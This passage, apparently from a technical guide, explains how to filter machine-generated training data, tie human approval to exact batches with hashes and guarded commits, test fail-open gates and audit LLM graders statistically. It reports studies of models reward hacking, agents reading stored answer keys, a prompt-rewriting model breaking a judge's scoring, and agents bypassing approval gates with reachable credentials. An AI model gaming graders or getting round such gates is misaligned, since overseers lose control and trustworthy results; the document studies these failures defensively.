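The independent filters were also weak. Song and colleagues call them "human gates", but they were automatic, with no human review of the code. A program can compile and have an acceptable length without solving the task. In the last round for Qwen2.5-Coder, the compile check raised the share of accepted programs that ran from 33.4% to 89.8%, but the model's accuracy still fell. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about filters that test correctness or about people who label the difficult cases.

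Gupta and Joshi's survey includes a study in which a model learned from the majority vote of its own answers. Supplying correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

### The admission procedure

An admission procedure has to catch isolated bad answers and also the repeated errors that a model might learn to exploit. For a stored set of outputs, it can run as follows:

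1. **Quarantine.** The pipeline writes every passed answer to a store that no training run can read.
2. **Independent checks.** Programs or models unrelated to the generator test each answer, for example by running its code or looking up its quotations.
3. **Escalation.** People judge the answers about which the grader is unsure.
4. **Random check.** People label a random sample of the confident passes.
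5. **Approval.** The developer freezes the batch, and an authorised person approves that exact version for training.
6. **Trial run.** The developer trains an isolated model on the batch and gives it held-out tests, which contain questions that no training data includes.
7. **Checkpoint.** The developer saves the current model and confirms that it loads.
8. **Full training.** The developer trains the model that people will use, if the trial met conditions set at the time of approval.

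The trial comes before full training because removing bad data afterwards usually means training again from an earlier checkpoint.

The second step can save reviewers a lot of work. Suppose the developer wants at most 1% of the confident passes to be bad. If the uncertainty score ranks passes with an AUROC of 0.78, people would have to review about 4,200 of the 6,600. Now suppose an independent check first removes half of the bad answers and 5% of the good ones, without regard to the grader's uncertainty. People then need to review only 1,934. If they misjudge 5% of those, the batch develops like this:

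| | Good | Bad | Bad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that the grader passes | 6,300 | 300 | 4.5% |
| Answers that also pass the independent check | 5,985 | 150 | 2.4% |
| Of these, confident passes | 4,159 | 42 | 1.0% |
| Of these, doubtful answers that reviewers pass | 1,735 | 5 | 0.3% |
| Frozen batch | 5,894 | 47 | 0.8% |

A second language model would probably catch fewer than half of the bad answers, since models tend to make the same mistakes. A second check works better if it looks for something different. In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used one gate to compare machine-written answers with their source passages and another to score their general quality. With the strongest generator, 62.9% of the samples failed at least one gate, but only 17.8% failed both.

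Even when gates reject different outputs, some of those rejections can be wrong. In a separate test, the quality gate passed only 14% to 45% of the answers that were faithful to their sources, depending on the judge model. So the developer needs human labels for the outputs each gate rejects as well as those it passes.

A fixed check should be able to block an answer even when an LLM judge approves it. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, recommends this after running systems in which one language model rewrites prompts and another scores the results. In an early version, the rewriting model replaced a judge's scoring instructions with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without ratings, and the software recorded a default 3 out of 5 each time. These 3s were closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings had been, so the system kept the broken prompt. An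 admission pipeline should treat a missing or unreadable verdict as doubt and send the answer to a person.

The person who approves the batch also needs a record of how each answer got into it. CuratorKIT, a software library that Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe in a companion paper, adds an entry to an answer's history at every step and never edits earlier entries. It keeps rejected answers and the reasons for rejecting them. For each run, it also saves the number of answers at every stage, a fingerprint of the settings and checksums of the output files. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, so anyone can compare checksums to confirm that the training file is the same as the approved batch.

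### Checking the confident answers

Nobody has read the 4,201 confident answers, so the developer needs to check a random sample. A simple rule is to label 300 and continue only if all of them are good. If 1% of the answers were bad, the chance of drawing 300 good ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If all 300 are good, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the bad share is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers sampled.

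This rule also blocks many batches that would meet the target:

| True bad share | Chance that all 300 are good |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

The confident answers in the example are 1% bad, as planned, but would fail the test 95% of the time. The developer can aim for a much lower bad share, which means more review, or set a looser limit and draw a larger sample. For example, passing a test that allows up to 12 bad answers in a sample of 1,000 would rule out a bad share of 2% or more with 95% confidence. The example's answers would pass that test about 79% of the time.

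After a failure, the developer should review more answers or improve the checks, and then test the new version with a fresh sample. Just drawing another 300 answers would give a bad set more chances to pass. A set that is 1% bad has a 5% chance of passing on a single attempt, but a 22% chance of passing at least once in five.

Reviewers' mistakes weaken the result too. If reviewers recognise only 70% of bad answers, finding none in a sample of 300 rules out a bad share above about 1.4%, rather than above 1%. Including items with known answers in the sample can show how many bad answers reviewers miss.

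Even if only 1% of the training answers are bad, they can do harm if they all demonstrate the same trick. In *Countdown-Code*, a 2026 study of models that cheat on a number puzzle, researchers fine-tuned models on about 15,600 examples, of which roughly 190 (1.2%) showed cheating. The study reports that this strongly affected later reinforcement learning. According to Gupta and Joshi, two of the six models began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all.

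Reviewers should record what is wrong with each bad answer they find. If two or three have the same fault, the developer can search the whole batch for it. The developer should remove every answer known to have the fault, even if the share of bad answers in the batch is below the limit.

### The trial run

A trial on part of the batch can miss a problem that the whole batch would cause. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, and a random tenth of the example's 5,941 answers would contain about five bad ones instead of 47. The full batch is small enough that the developer can afford to train a copy of the real model on all of it. For a larger batch, a smaller model would cost less to train but may be too weak to find the same exploits.

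The trained model must not have access to the tests. Wahi reports that some agents found stored answer keys and scored 100%, when their real pass rate was 68%. Wahi's later system runs agents where they can't read such files and adds some test cases that agents can pass only by cheating, so a perfect score shows that an agent cheated. The trial should also include prompts that resemble the training data, since Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment that appeared only under such prompts.

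One short run may not be enough, particularly for reinforcement learning. *SimHack* (2026) draws on 325 training runs on coding tasks and finds that when cheating takes hold depends on the training method and chance as well as the model's initial tendency to cheat. Another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey planted eight biases in a judge. Models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A clean trial of 100 steps would therefore be weak evidence about a run of 1,000.

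*SimHack* also describes a simulator that predicts when cheating will begin, so comparing plans takes fewer resources. Its predictions were more accurate than estimates from five real runs of the planned training. The researchers used the simulator to find risky prompts and choose the order of the tasks, which delayed the start of cheating by 96.6% in later real runs. Moving from easy tasks to hard ones made cheating worse.

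Reinforcement learning has no finished batch to freeze, so the approval has to cover the questions, the grader version and the stopping conditions. During training, the developer should compare the reward with a trusted measure of accuracy. If the reward rises while accuracy stalls or falls, the model may be exploiting the grader. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both of the grader's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, because they can change. In one study they cite, an LLM judge rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

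Using a trusted checker for some of the training steps can also limit the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used the correct checker once every ten steps, models that would have plateaued kept improving. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it every second step. In most cases the models still produced the pattern that fooled the faulty checker, but combined it with correct work.

### What the data loses when doubtful answers go

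Dropping all doubtful answers takes less work than reviewing them and keeps bad answers out. In the example, it would also remove 1,826 good answers, about 31% of those that had passed the independent check. The good answers removed are unlikely to be typical, because graders' judgments tend to be uncertain on difficult questions and unusual solutions.

The loss of hard questions can grow if the developer repeats the filtering. Suppose 20% of the questions are hard, and the pipeline drops 60% of the answers to hard questions and 10% of the others. Hard questions then make up 10% of the training set. If each later round draws its questions in the proportions left by the previous one, the share falls to 4.7% after the second round and 2.1% after the third. The measured share of bad answers may stay low throughout, because the test samples contain fewer and fewer hard questions.

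Shopify, whose software runs online shops, describes a similar gap in the data for its assistant Sidekick. One part of Sidekick turns a merchant's request into a database search for customers. Its developers had trained it on tens of thousands of successful past searches, so it had never seen a request that it should refuse. Shopify doesn't store customers' occupations, so when a merchant asked for customers who are doctors, Sidekick wrote a search that found nobody. The merchant could take this to mean that no customer was a doctor.

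Shopify bought about 1,200 human-labelled examples, half of them refusals, and gave some of them to four language models as a guide for labelling the larger set. The pipeline changed a label only if all four models agreed on the verdict and the reasoning, and dropped the examples on which they disagreed. This raised the pass rate to 0.798, from 0.762 when the two sets were simply merged. Shopify writes that a person should decide when the models disagree. Because the pipeline drops those examples instead, the new data may lack the requests closest to the line between answering and refusing.

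Labelling the doubtful answers fills some of these gaps and finds more errors per hour. In the example, reviewers would see 108 bad answers among the 1,934 doubtful ones, but only about 19 among the same number of confident ones. The good answers add difficult material to the training set, and the bad ones can serve as negative examples for a better grader or to test whether the next grader still makes the same mistakes. The developer should not add these labels to the calibration set as if they were a random sample, because they would make the grader look worse than it is.

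The pipeline can also try to repair rejected answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared two methods. The first, a plain retry, generated a new answer from the same prompt. The second diagnosed the fault, then changed the settings or rewrote the answer. With the strongest generator, the second method recovered 72.7% of rejected samples, compared with 34.6% for the plain retry. It was also better at keeping out faults the researchers had planted.

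Each time a model repairs an answer, the answer gets another chance to get past the same grader. Wahi warns that a model that revises its work in response to a grader's objections may learn to satisfy the grader without solving the task. The developer should send repaired answers to a different check, or have people label a sample of them separately.

The rejected answers need a random check as well, because some good answers never reach the doubtful group. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, which found that 38.5% were correct. Many of these correct answers had been rejected because of their language, format or notation. If a grader always fails one valid way of writing an answer, the next model's training data will contain few examples of it, however carefully people review the answers that pass.

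All this work may help little when the generator is already good. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that filtering the fine-tuning data improved a model's match with reference answers by 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the data came from the weakest generator, but by only 0.003 when it came from the two stronger ones. They note that such small differences could be noise. But their test measured average quality, which can easily hide a rare exploit or a missing type of question. If the trial run shows no gain from filtering, the developer can reduce the routine review but should still look for repeated errors and check what the filters remove.

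## Enforcing the approval at the irreversible step

When a person approves a training batch, they usually click a button on a review page, and the page adds a line such as "Alice approved batch 14" to a log. A different program starts the training. If that program doesn't check for an approval, it will start the training whether or not Alice clicked.

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that the person who approved a code change typically also held the login used to carry it out. An AI agent may now hold that login while the person reads the change elsewhere, so the agent can act without the person's approval.

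Looking for Alice's name in the log is not enough either, because its entry doesn't identify the version of the batch she read or the rules she applied. Someone may edit the batch after her review, or another script may send data to training by a route that has no check. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested five open-source agent frameworks that can pause for approval before an action. In all five, another action in the same step could still run during the pause. If the check crashes, the software may also carry on as if it had passed.

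### Hashes and append-only records

A cryptographic hash can tie an approval to an exact file. The hash is a checksum computed from the file's contents, and in practice nobody can make a different file with the same hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. If two hashes differ, the files differ, but the hashes don't show what changed or whether it matters.

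For a batch, the developer can hash every answer, put those hashes in a list, and hash the list. This single short hash covers the whole batch, and comparing two lists shows which answers changed.

The approval belongs in an append-only ledger, where programs can add entries but cannot change or delete old ones. In some ledgers, each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so anyone who alters an old entry has to recompute all the later ones to hide the change. Digital signatures make hiding a change harder still, because only the holder of a secret key can produce them.

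The US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies recommend digital signatures for trusted versions of AI data (NSA, 2025). The agencies also recommend tracking changes to the data in signed, append-only ledgers, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025).

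### How a guarded commit works

To commit a change is to make it take effect. In the guarded commit that Bindschaedler and colleagues propose, only one small program, the commit adapter, can take the irreversible step. It alone holds the credential (the key or password) that the step requires, so an agent that wants to train on a batch has to ask the adapter. The process has four stages:

1. A transaction manager, separate from the agent, opens a case for the action. It fixes the version of the approval policy and notes how far the ledger has got.
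2. A validator checks the planned steps. Every route to the irreversible step must include the kind of approval that the policy requires for that route.
3. A person reviews the item and the evidence, then approves, edits or rejects it. The system adds the decision to the ledger, with hashes of the item and the evidence.
4. The adapter compares the ledger entry with the action it is about to take, and either acts or blocks the action.

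The adapter acts only if all four of these conditions hold:

| Condition | Example of what it prevents |
|---|---|
| The path taken included an approval that counts for that path | A general reviewer approves medical answers that need a doctor |
| The reviewer decided under the policy version fixed at the start | Someone uses an approval given under older, looser rules |
| The item's hash equals the hash in the approval | Someone edits the batch after the review |
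| Any reused or automatic approval still meets the policy's tests | Someone reuses the approval of a reviewer who has since lost that role |

The software that runs the steps, rather than the language model, records the path taken, because the model could record an approval that did not happen.

If the policy version is fixed when a case starts, open cases will continue under the old version even after the developer finds a fault and tightens the policy. The developer should therefore cancel those cases and start them again.

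The design fails if the agent can reach the credential. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding tools typically run commands where the user's credentials are within reach, so an agent could bypass the adapter. They suggest issuing short-lived keys that work for one action on one item, blocking network access to the training system except through the adapter, or keeping the key outside the agent's sandbox. Even then, anyone who controls the transaction manager, the validator, the adapter or the ledger service can defeat the gate.

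### Approving one training batch

In the running example, a person approves the frozen batch of 5,941 answers before the trial run and full training. The developer can make the adapter the only program that copies files into the storage that full training reads. The trial run uses separate storage.

The reviewer sees how the 6,600 answers the grader passed were reduced to 5,941, what people found in the random sample, and which faults they recorded. The reviewer can also open any answer. SLSA's *Source*, part of a standard for securing the software supply chain, requires a clear representation of what accepting a change will produce. The page should therefore show the stored files that the hashes cover. If it loads only the first 100 answers, the approval will cover thousands that the reviewer could not open.

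The ledger entry for this batch could look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Item | The hash of the list of 5,941 answers |
| Evidence | Hashes of the reports and samples on the review page, and the version of the software that displayed them |
| Decision | Approved by Alice as data reviewer, with the time |
| Policy | Version 7, which allows at most 12 bad answers in a random sample of 1,000 |
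| Purpose | Full training of one named model, if the trial meets the listed conditions |
| Expiry | 14 days after the decision |

If an engineer then corrects a date in one answer, the hashes of both the answer and the list change, and the adapter blocks the batch. The correction may well be an improvement, but the hash check does not distinguish it from a planted backdoor.

The other 5,940 hashes still match, so the review page can show Alice the one answer that changed. If she approves the correction, the new entry contains the hashes of the old batch, the edit and the new batch, and the adapter will accept only the new batch. SLSA lists a similar example control, in which any change after approval cancels all earlier approvals, though the same people may approve the new version. The trial run used the old batch, so the policy has to specify whether such a small edit requires another trial.

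If the training system fails to start after the approval, the adapter retries with an identifier derived from the hash of the ledger entry. This prevents the same job from running twice, but only if the training system checks for repeated identifiers.

Three months later, the developer may want to train a second model on the same batch. Under the SLSA rules, an approval applies only to its context, such as one branch of a code repository, and moving the content elsewhere requires another review. Bindschaedler and colleagues allow reuse if the policy version is the same, the new context matches the old one, and the first reviewer still has the authority to approve. The developer can include the model's purpose in the context, so that approval for an internal experiment does not cover a public model.

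If an earlier decision can validly be reused, the system adds a ledger entry that points back to it. Otherwise, the request goes to a person.

### What the tests and the replay found

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the validator on 999 artificial plans. It accepted every sound plan and rejected every plan in which the approval was missing, was of the wrong kind, or covered only some of the routes. Because the researchers wrote both the plans and the faults, this shows that the algorithm does what they intended, but not that a real gate would stop an agent trying to get around it.

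They also replayed 271,035 public records of people reviewing code changes, machine translations and writing suggestions. The recomputed hash matched the recorded one for all 252,386 records that included the item itself. This confirms that the stored items can be recovered exactly, though the replay did not involve a live system.

The replay also estimated how many reviews a system could skip. The replay reused an earlier decision when the context matched exactly, then added automatic rules, such as one that approves code changes affecting only documentation. The last column below covers reuse and rules together.

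| Type of review | Records | Reviews skipped by reuse | Reviews skipped by reuse and rules | Skipped reviews where the person had decided differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 33,056 | 0.9% | 8.5% | About 1% |
| Translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 25.0% | About 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 72.0% | About 38% |

Skipping reviews worked well only for code, where few contexts repeated and most of the saving came from the documentation rule. For translations, reuse alone contradicted the recorded decision in about a third of the skipped cases. These disagreements don't prove that skipping the review caused errors, because cases were matched on source text and language pair but not on the machine's draft, and different people may edit the same draft differently.

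The automatic rule for translations did worse. It skipped reviews of short, low-risk passages that had passed terminology and structure checks, but people had decided differently on about 63% of the additional reviews it skipped. The researchers could trace these cases to the rule because the ledger recorded why each review was skipped. A keyword search of all the translation disagreements found examples of clumsy phrasing and poor word order, which the rule did not check.

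The public records contained no proof of the reviewers' authority, so a real system might have to reject some of the reuse counted here. To test the authority check, the researchers assigned invented credentials to the records. The check blocked every case in which the credential was missing, expired or for the wrong role.

Nobody has yet compared a guarded commit with an ordinary approval system in real use. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose running both on the same work and measuring, among other things, how quickly people can trace a bad publication to its cause under each. Until then, the case for the design is mainly theoretical. The design also covers only one decision at each gate, whereas the highest level of SLSA's source standard requires two trusted people to agree on every change to protected code. The adapter can check that an approval is valid, but not whether the reviewer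 judged the batch well.

A developer whose system already has equivalent checks would gain little, but none of the coding agents, policy checkers and workflow engines that the researchers surveyed met all four conditions without extra work.

### When the gate itself breaks

A gate fails open if a fault in it lets the action through, and fails closed if the fault blocks the action. In August 2026, Jarmak described a check that was meant to stop a coding system from changing code until there was a reproducible failure to fix. The check relied on another program and failed open when that program was missing. It was still installed but no longer blocked changes.

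A separate approval queue of Jarmak's also failed. It was supposed to hold certain actions until a person decided, but scripts could bypass it when some of its components were missing. Both cases come from one developer's systems, so they don't indicate how common such failures are.

Checks often fail open by default. Users of Claude Code can attach a hook, a script that runs before an action and can block it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the action usually still goes ahead if the hook is missing, crashes or times out. Even a hook that ends with exit code 1, the conventional Unix code for failure, does not normally block the action; it has to end with code 2. Users can make many hooks fail closed by setting the "onFailure" option to "block".

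A single system can wrongly block a step or wrongly allow it. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a project can require certain checks before anyone merges a change. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* explains that these must pass on the latest version of the code, so an earlier pass does not cover a later edit. If a filter skips an entire workflow, its checks stay pending and block the merge. But if a condition skips a single job, the job reports "Success", and GitHub's *Status checks* warns that this doesn't block a merge even when the check is required. A job that depends on a failed job is also skipped, so an early failure may allow the merge.

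Some developers make their gates fail open, which means an action proceeds if the gate itself has an error. *Reason Less, Verify More*, a 2026 paper on rule-based gates for AI agents, takes this approach to avoid blocking valid actions. This is reasonable when someone can easily undo the action. Before an irreversible step, the gate should fail closed, since an outage then only delays the step.

If a delay could cause serious harm, the gate needs an emergency exception. Jarmak recommends recording who is responsible for the exception, the reason for it, its scope, the evidence available and the required follow-up. With a guarded commit, the exception can be a special ledger entry that only certain people may create, so the adapter still needs a valid record before it acts.

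### Testing the gate

A team can find many of these faults by causing them on purpose. Jarmak advises doing this in a contained environment, because removing part of a live gate could let a real action through. For the training pipeline, the team can use a dummy batch and a stand-in for the training system, and record the expected results before the test.

| What the team does | What should happen |
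|---|---|
| Requests training without an approval | Training does not start, and the batch goes to a reviewer |
| Rejects the batch, then tries every other route, including a direct request with the agent's login | Training does not start by any route |
| Starts a parallel training request while approval is pending | The request waits for the decision |
| Changes one character in one answer after approval | Training does not start, and the reviewer sees the changed answer |
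| Shuts down the ledger, removes a program the adapter needs, or makes a check time out | Training does not start, and an alert reports an outage rather than a rejection |
| Uses an expired approval, or one from a reviewer who has lost the role | Training does not start, and the system requests a new approval |
| Uses an approval given under another policy version | Training does not start |
| Interrupts the adapter just after training starts, then lets it retry | Only one training run takes place |
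| Submits the unchanged batch with a valid approval | Training starts |

The tests should include a valid request, because a gate that blocked everything would pass most of the others. The team should check the result in the stand-in training system, since a log entry reading "blocked" does not prove that no files arrived.

Anthropic's documentation describes a one-minute test for a Claude Code hook. The user sets "onFailure" to "block" and, with the hook's script missing, asks Claude to run a harmless command, such as listing the files in a folder. If the command runs, the gate fails open. The team should repeat such tests after every change to the software, the policy or the permissions, because an update can remove a program the gate needs even when nobody has changed the gate itself.

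## Auditing the decisions no person saw

When a pipeline sends only uncertain verdicts to people, reviewers don't see the mistakes that have low uncertainty scores. At SCOPE's threshold in the running example, the pipeline acts on 7,000 verdicts without human review, and about 330 of them are wrong. If the model being graded started inventing convincing quotations and the number of wrong verdicts among these 7,000 rose to 1,000, the reviewers' queue might look the same, because the new mistakes would also have low scores and never reach it.

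To find such mistakes, the developer needs an audit sample. The pipeline draws items at random, regardless of the grader's confidence, and people label them without seeing the grader's verdict. The random check in the admission procedure does this once, for the confident passes in a single batch. An audit continues as long as the pipeline runs and also includes answers the grader marked as failing. People already label escalated items, so these need no extra labels as long as the pipeline records the grader's verdict on them too.

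### Sizing and weighting the sample

The sample size depends on the smallest change in the error rate that the developer needs to detect. Suppose 5% of the automated verdicts are normally wrong, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 10%. A weekly sample of 220 verdicts, with an alarm at 17 or more errors, would catch the rise about nine times in ten and raise a false alarm in about one normal week in twenty. Catching a rise to 7.5% as reliably would take a sample of about 780. A pipeline that makes 70,000 decisions a week needs almost the same sample sizes, so the share of decisions that people need to check falls as the pipeline grows.

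Reviewers' mistakes can also trigger the alarm. If reviewers misjudge 5% of the sample, a true error rate of 5% will be measured as about 9.5%. A second reviewer should recheck every automated verdict that the first reviewer contradicts.

The developer can take more labels from the verdicts that could do the most damage, but then has to weight the results. Suppose the pipeline acts on all 10,000 verdicts, and people audit 300 passes and 100 fails:

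| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the run | 6,600 | 3,400 |
| Answers audited | 300 | 100 |
| Wrong verdicts found | 14 | 21 |
| Answers that each audited one represents | 22 | 34 |
| Estimated wrong verdicts in the run | 308 | 714 |

The estimated number of good answers is 6,600 − 308 + 714 = 7,006, or 70%. Without the weights, the developer would count 307 good answers among the 400 and conclude that 77% were good.

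The best split depends on what the audit is for. Neyman allocation, a standard rule in survey statistics, samples each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of the measured quantity. It would divide the labels equally between passes and fails to estimate the share of good answers. It would put 98% of the labels on passes to estimate the cost of errors, using the earlier costs of 100 for a false accept and 2 for a false reject. By the same reasoning, verdicts that feed a training file need far more auditing than those that feed a dashboard. The developer should still label some fails every week to catch repeated false rejects.

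### Correcting a run's average score

A grader's errors can make a run's pass rate wrong no matter how many answers it marks. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a grader that is right on 90% of answers can produce a pass rate up to 10 points too high or too low. Without further assumptions, such a grader can reliably rank two models only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points. Averaging only the confident verdicts can add another bias if the grader abstains more often on some models' answers than on others'.

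Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the pass rate with a formula from 1978, originally for imperfect screening tests. Let θ be the true share of good answers. The grader in the running example passes 90% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones, so its pass rate is

0.9 × θ + 0.1 × (1 − θ) = 0.1 + 0.8 × θ

Setting this equal to the observed 0.66 and solving for θ gives 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.70. In general, if p is the pass rate, q₁ the share of good answers that pass and q₀ the share of bad answers that fail:

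θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The raw pass rate is too low for good models and too high for poor ones. With this grader, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, and one that is right 20% of the time scores 26%. A true improvement of 10 points shows up as only 8 points.

The developer has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from human labels, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give this approximate variance for the corrected score, where n is the number of graded answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of good and bad answers with human labels:

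variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

With 10,000 graded answers and 500 labels, 350 good and 150 bad, the 95% confidence interval is 70% plus or minus 3.5 points. Grading a million more answers by machine would reduce the margin only to 3.3 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* also estimates scores from a judge's error rates, and can do so separately for kinds of output where the judge's reliability differs.

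Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same labels differently. It starts with the grader's pass rate on the unlabelled answers, then adds the average difference between human and grader on the labelled ones. If people pass 350 of the 500 and the grader passes 330, the estimate is

66% + (70% − 66%) = 70%

If the grader's verdicts are only weakly related to the human labels, the PPI estimate can be less precise than the labels alone. The refined version takes a weighted average of the PPI estimate and the plain human pass rate, with the weight chosen to minimise the variance. In the example, PPI gets a weight of about 0.71, and the margin of error is 2.6 points, compared with 4.0 for the 500 human labels alone.

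PPI is more precise here, but it needs labels from the run being scored. The 1978 formula still works if the share of good answers has changed since the labelling, as long as q₀ and q₁ have not.

### How many labels a grader can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that when the grader is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, any such correction can at best halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision, however many answers the grader marks.

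The saving in human labels depends on ρ, the correlation between those labels and the grader's verdicts. Combined with the verdicts, n human labels are worth at most n / (1 − ρ²) human labels alone. If the grader is right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so the verdicts can at most double the value of the human labels.

The reason is easiest to see with a strong model. Suppose 95% of its answers are good and the grader is still right on 90% of each kind. Of 10,000 answers, the grader fails 450 of the 500 bad ones and 950 of the 9,500 good ones, so two-thirds of its fails are mistakes. People have to label many answers to separate the model's errors from the grader's. The table applies the formula to the running example's grader:

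| True share of good answers | Human labels needed with the grader, to match 1,000 without it |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 400 |
| 90% | about 610 |
| 95% | about 750 |

In the first row the saving exceeds a factor of two, which is consistent with the theorem because the grader is more accurate than the model. The theorem also assumes that people label a random sample, that both the grader and people give pass-or-fail verdicts, and that the estimate is unbiased. For graders that give probabilities, Dorner and colleagues prove the limit only for PPI.

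In their experiments with models from 2024, the factor for pass-or-fail verdicts stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities helped a little. The limit may not apply where checking the work is much easier than doing it, or where the developer has enough data to train a specialised grader. If a grader makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to four.

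The limit applies to average scores. When the task is to sort individual answers, a grader can still do most of the reviewing, with people checking only the doubtful ones. But a developer who wants to know how good a new frontier model is should expect to need nearly as many human labels as without a grader.

### When a whole run goes to a person

The corrected interval can also be used to decide whole runs. A run passes if the interval lies entirely above the pass mark, fails if it lies entirely below, and goes to a person if the interval includes the mark.

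With 500 labels and PPI, the running example's interval is 67.4% to 72.6%. The run would pass if the pass mark were 65% and fail if it were 75%. At 68%, which is inside the interval, the pipeline would hand the decision to a person. Using the raw pass rate of 66% would have failed the run at that mark, and the wrong result would have looked conclusive because the raw rate's sampling error is less than one point with 10,000 graded answers.

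The person can order more labels, look for faults in the test, or postpone the run. If the estimate stayed at 70%, about 920 labels in total would raise the lower end of the interval to 68%. The developer should set the number of extra labels beforehand, because stopping as soon as the interval is above the threshold would let more poor runs pass by luck.

When the decision is whether a new model beats the old one, the interval should be for the difference between them and should be compared with zero. Fiedler (2026) warns in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that near-ties are fragile even after correction, since a small remaining bias can make either model look better. An irreversible step still needs a person's approval, even when the result is clear.

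### When a threshold expires

A threshold and the error rates used to correct a score are valid for only one combination of evaluated model, grader and tasks. The developer should store the versions of all three with the threshold and stop using that threshold when any of them changes.

An automated judge can miss more errors when the model it grades is stronger. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 15 language models judged one another's answers without a reference answer. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, detected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, which is the drop Gupta and Joshi cite. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy to spot, while strong models tended to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it.

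A more capable judge helped little, as GPT-4o's advantage over a small judge shrank when strong models wrote the answers. The study compared different models, so it does not show how quickly detection falls as a single model improves in training. Gupta and Joshi say nobody has yet measured this directly in reinforcement learning.

Old error rates can also make a model appear to improve when it has not. Suppose a new model is still right 70% of the time, but its mistakes are more convincing and the grader now catches 60% of them instead of 90%. The pass rate rises to 75%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives an estimated accuracy of 81%.

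Fiedler found errors of this kind in real data. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a Youden's index (J, which is 1 for a perfect grader) of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. With shared error rates, one biology comparison confidently favoured the worse model. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing a correction. The developer should not share the correction if the confidence interval for the difference in J excludes zero, and sharing may still be unsafe if the interval includes zero.

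The grader may change without the developer's knowledge if a provider updates the model behind the same name. Regrading the same labelled answers every day would reveal many of these changes and require no new labels.

In tests by Kotte, the worst failures came when thresholds calibrated on one dataset, with a 10% error target, were used on another. Thresholds for finding names were moved from news to social media or Wikipedia, and those for answering questions from trivia to search queries. The error rate among released outputs exceeded the target in 14 of 16 runs, and in the other two the system released almost nothing. The models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new material, so meeting the target would have required holding back at least a third of it, and in the hardest case 83%.

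Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *CS-WCP*, tested LLM judges on 336 moves from one task to another. Their method returns one verdict when it is sure and both when it is not, and aims to include the correct one 90% of the time. With the old task's calibration, it missed that target on 128 moves. Adjusting for how common each type of item was in the new data, which required no labels, reduced this to 48. But the method then returned an average of 1.87 verdicts, so it usually left the decision open. They also show that unlabelled data cannot limit the damage if the judge has become less accurate on the same type of item. A labelled audit can detect some of these changes, though passing it does not prove that the old calibration still holds.

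Unlabelled data can still give early warning. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared the mix of verdicts in each window of 50 items with the usual mix. This simple test detected 95% to 99% of changes in how common each correct answer was, while detectors based on confidence missed these changes. In the running example, a jump in the pass rate from 66% to 80% would trigger the test. The jump could mean the model has improved or has learned to fool the grader, and only human labels can show which.

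### Why labels on accepted items are not enough

A pipeline could try to repair its threshold automatically by checking what it accepts and adjusting after each result. Kotte tested one such method, adaptive conformal inference, which coped well with gradual change. When the test data came from later in the same datasets, it missed the target in 1 of 25 cases, compared with 15 for a fixed threshold. But on the 16 moves to new datasets, it missed the target 14 times at each of seven adjustment speeds, the same number as the fixed threshold.

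The method gets feedback on errors only for items it has accepted. It has to accept some items of a new kind to test whether they are safe, and any mistakes count against the target. Kotte proves that no method with this kind of feedback can guarantee the target under every possible change unless it accepts nothing. An adversary can wait for the first accepted item and make it wrong, so that the error rate is 100%.

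Kotte then tried a monitor with full feedback, which receives the correct result for every item, including those it holds back. It can therefore test a threshold on new material before accepting anything. It stayed within the target error rate on the 16 moves only because it released nothing. Where the target was reachable, it released 65% of the outputs in a data-extraction task, with no errors among them, and 97% in a name-finding task, with an error rate of 25.8% against a target of 40%.

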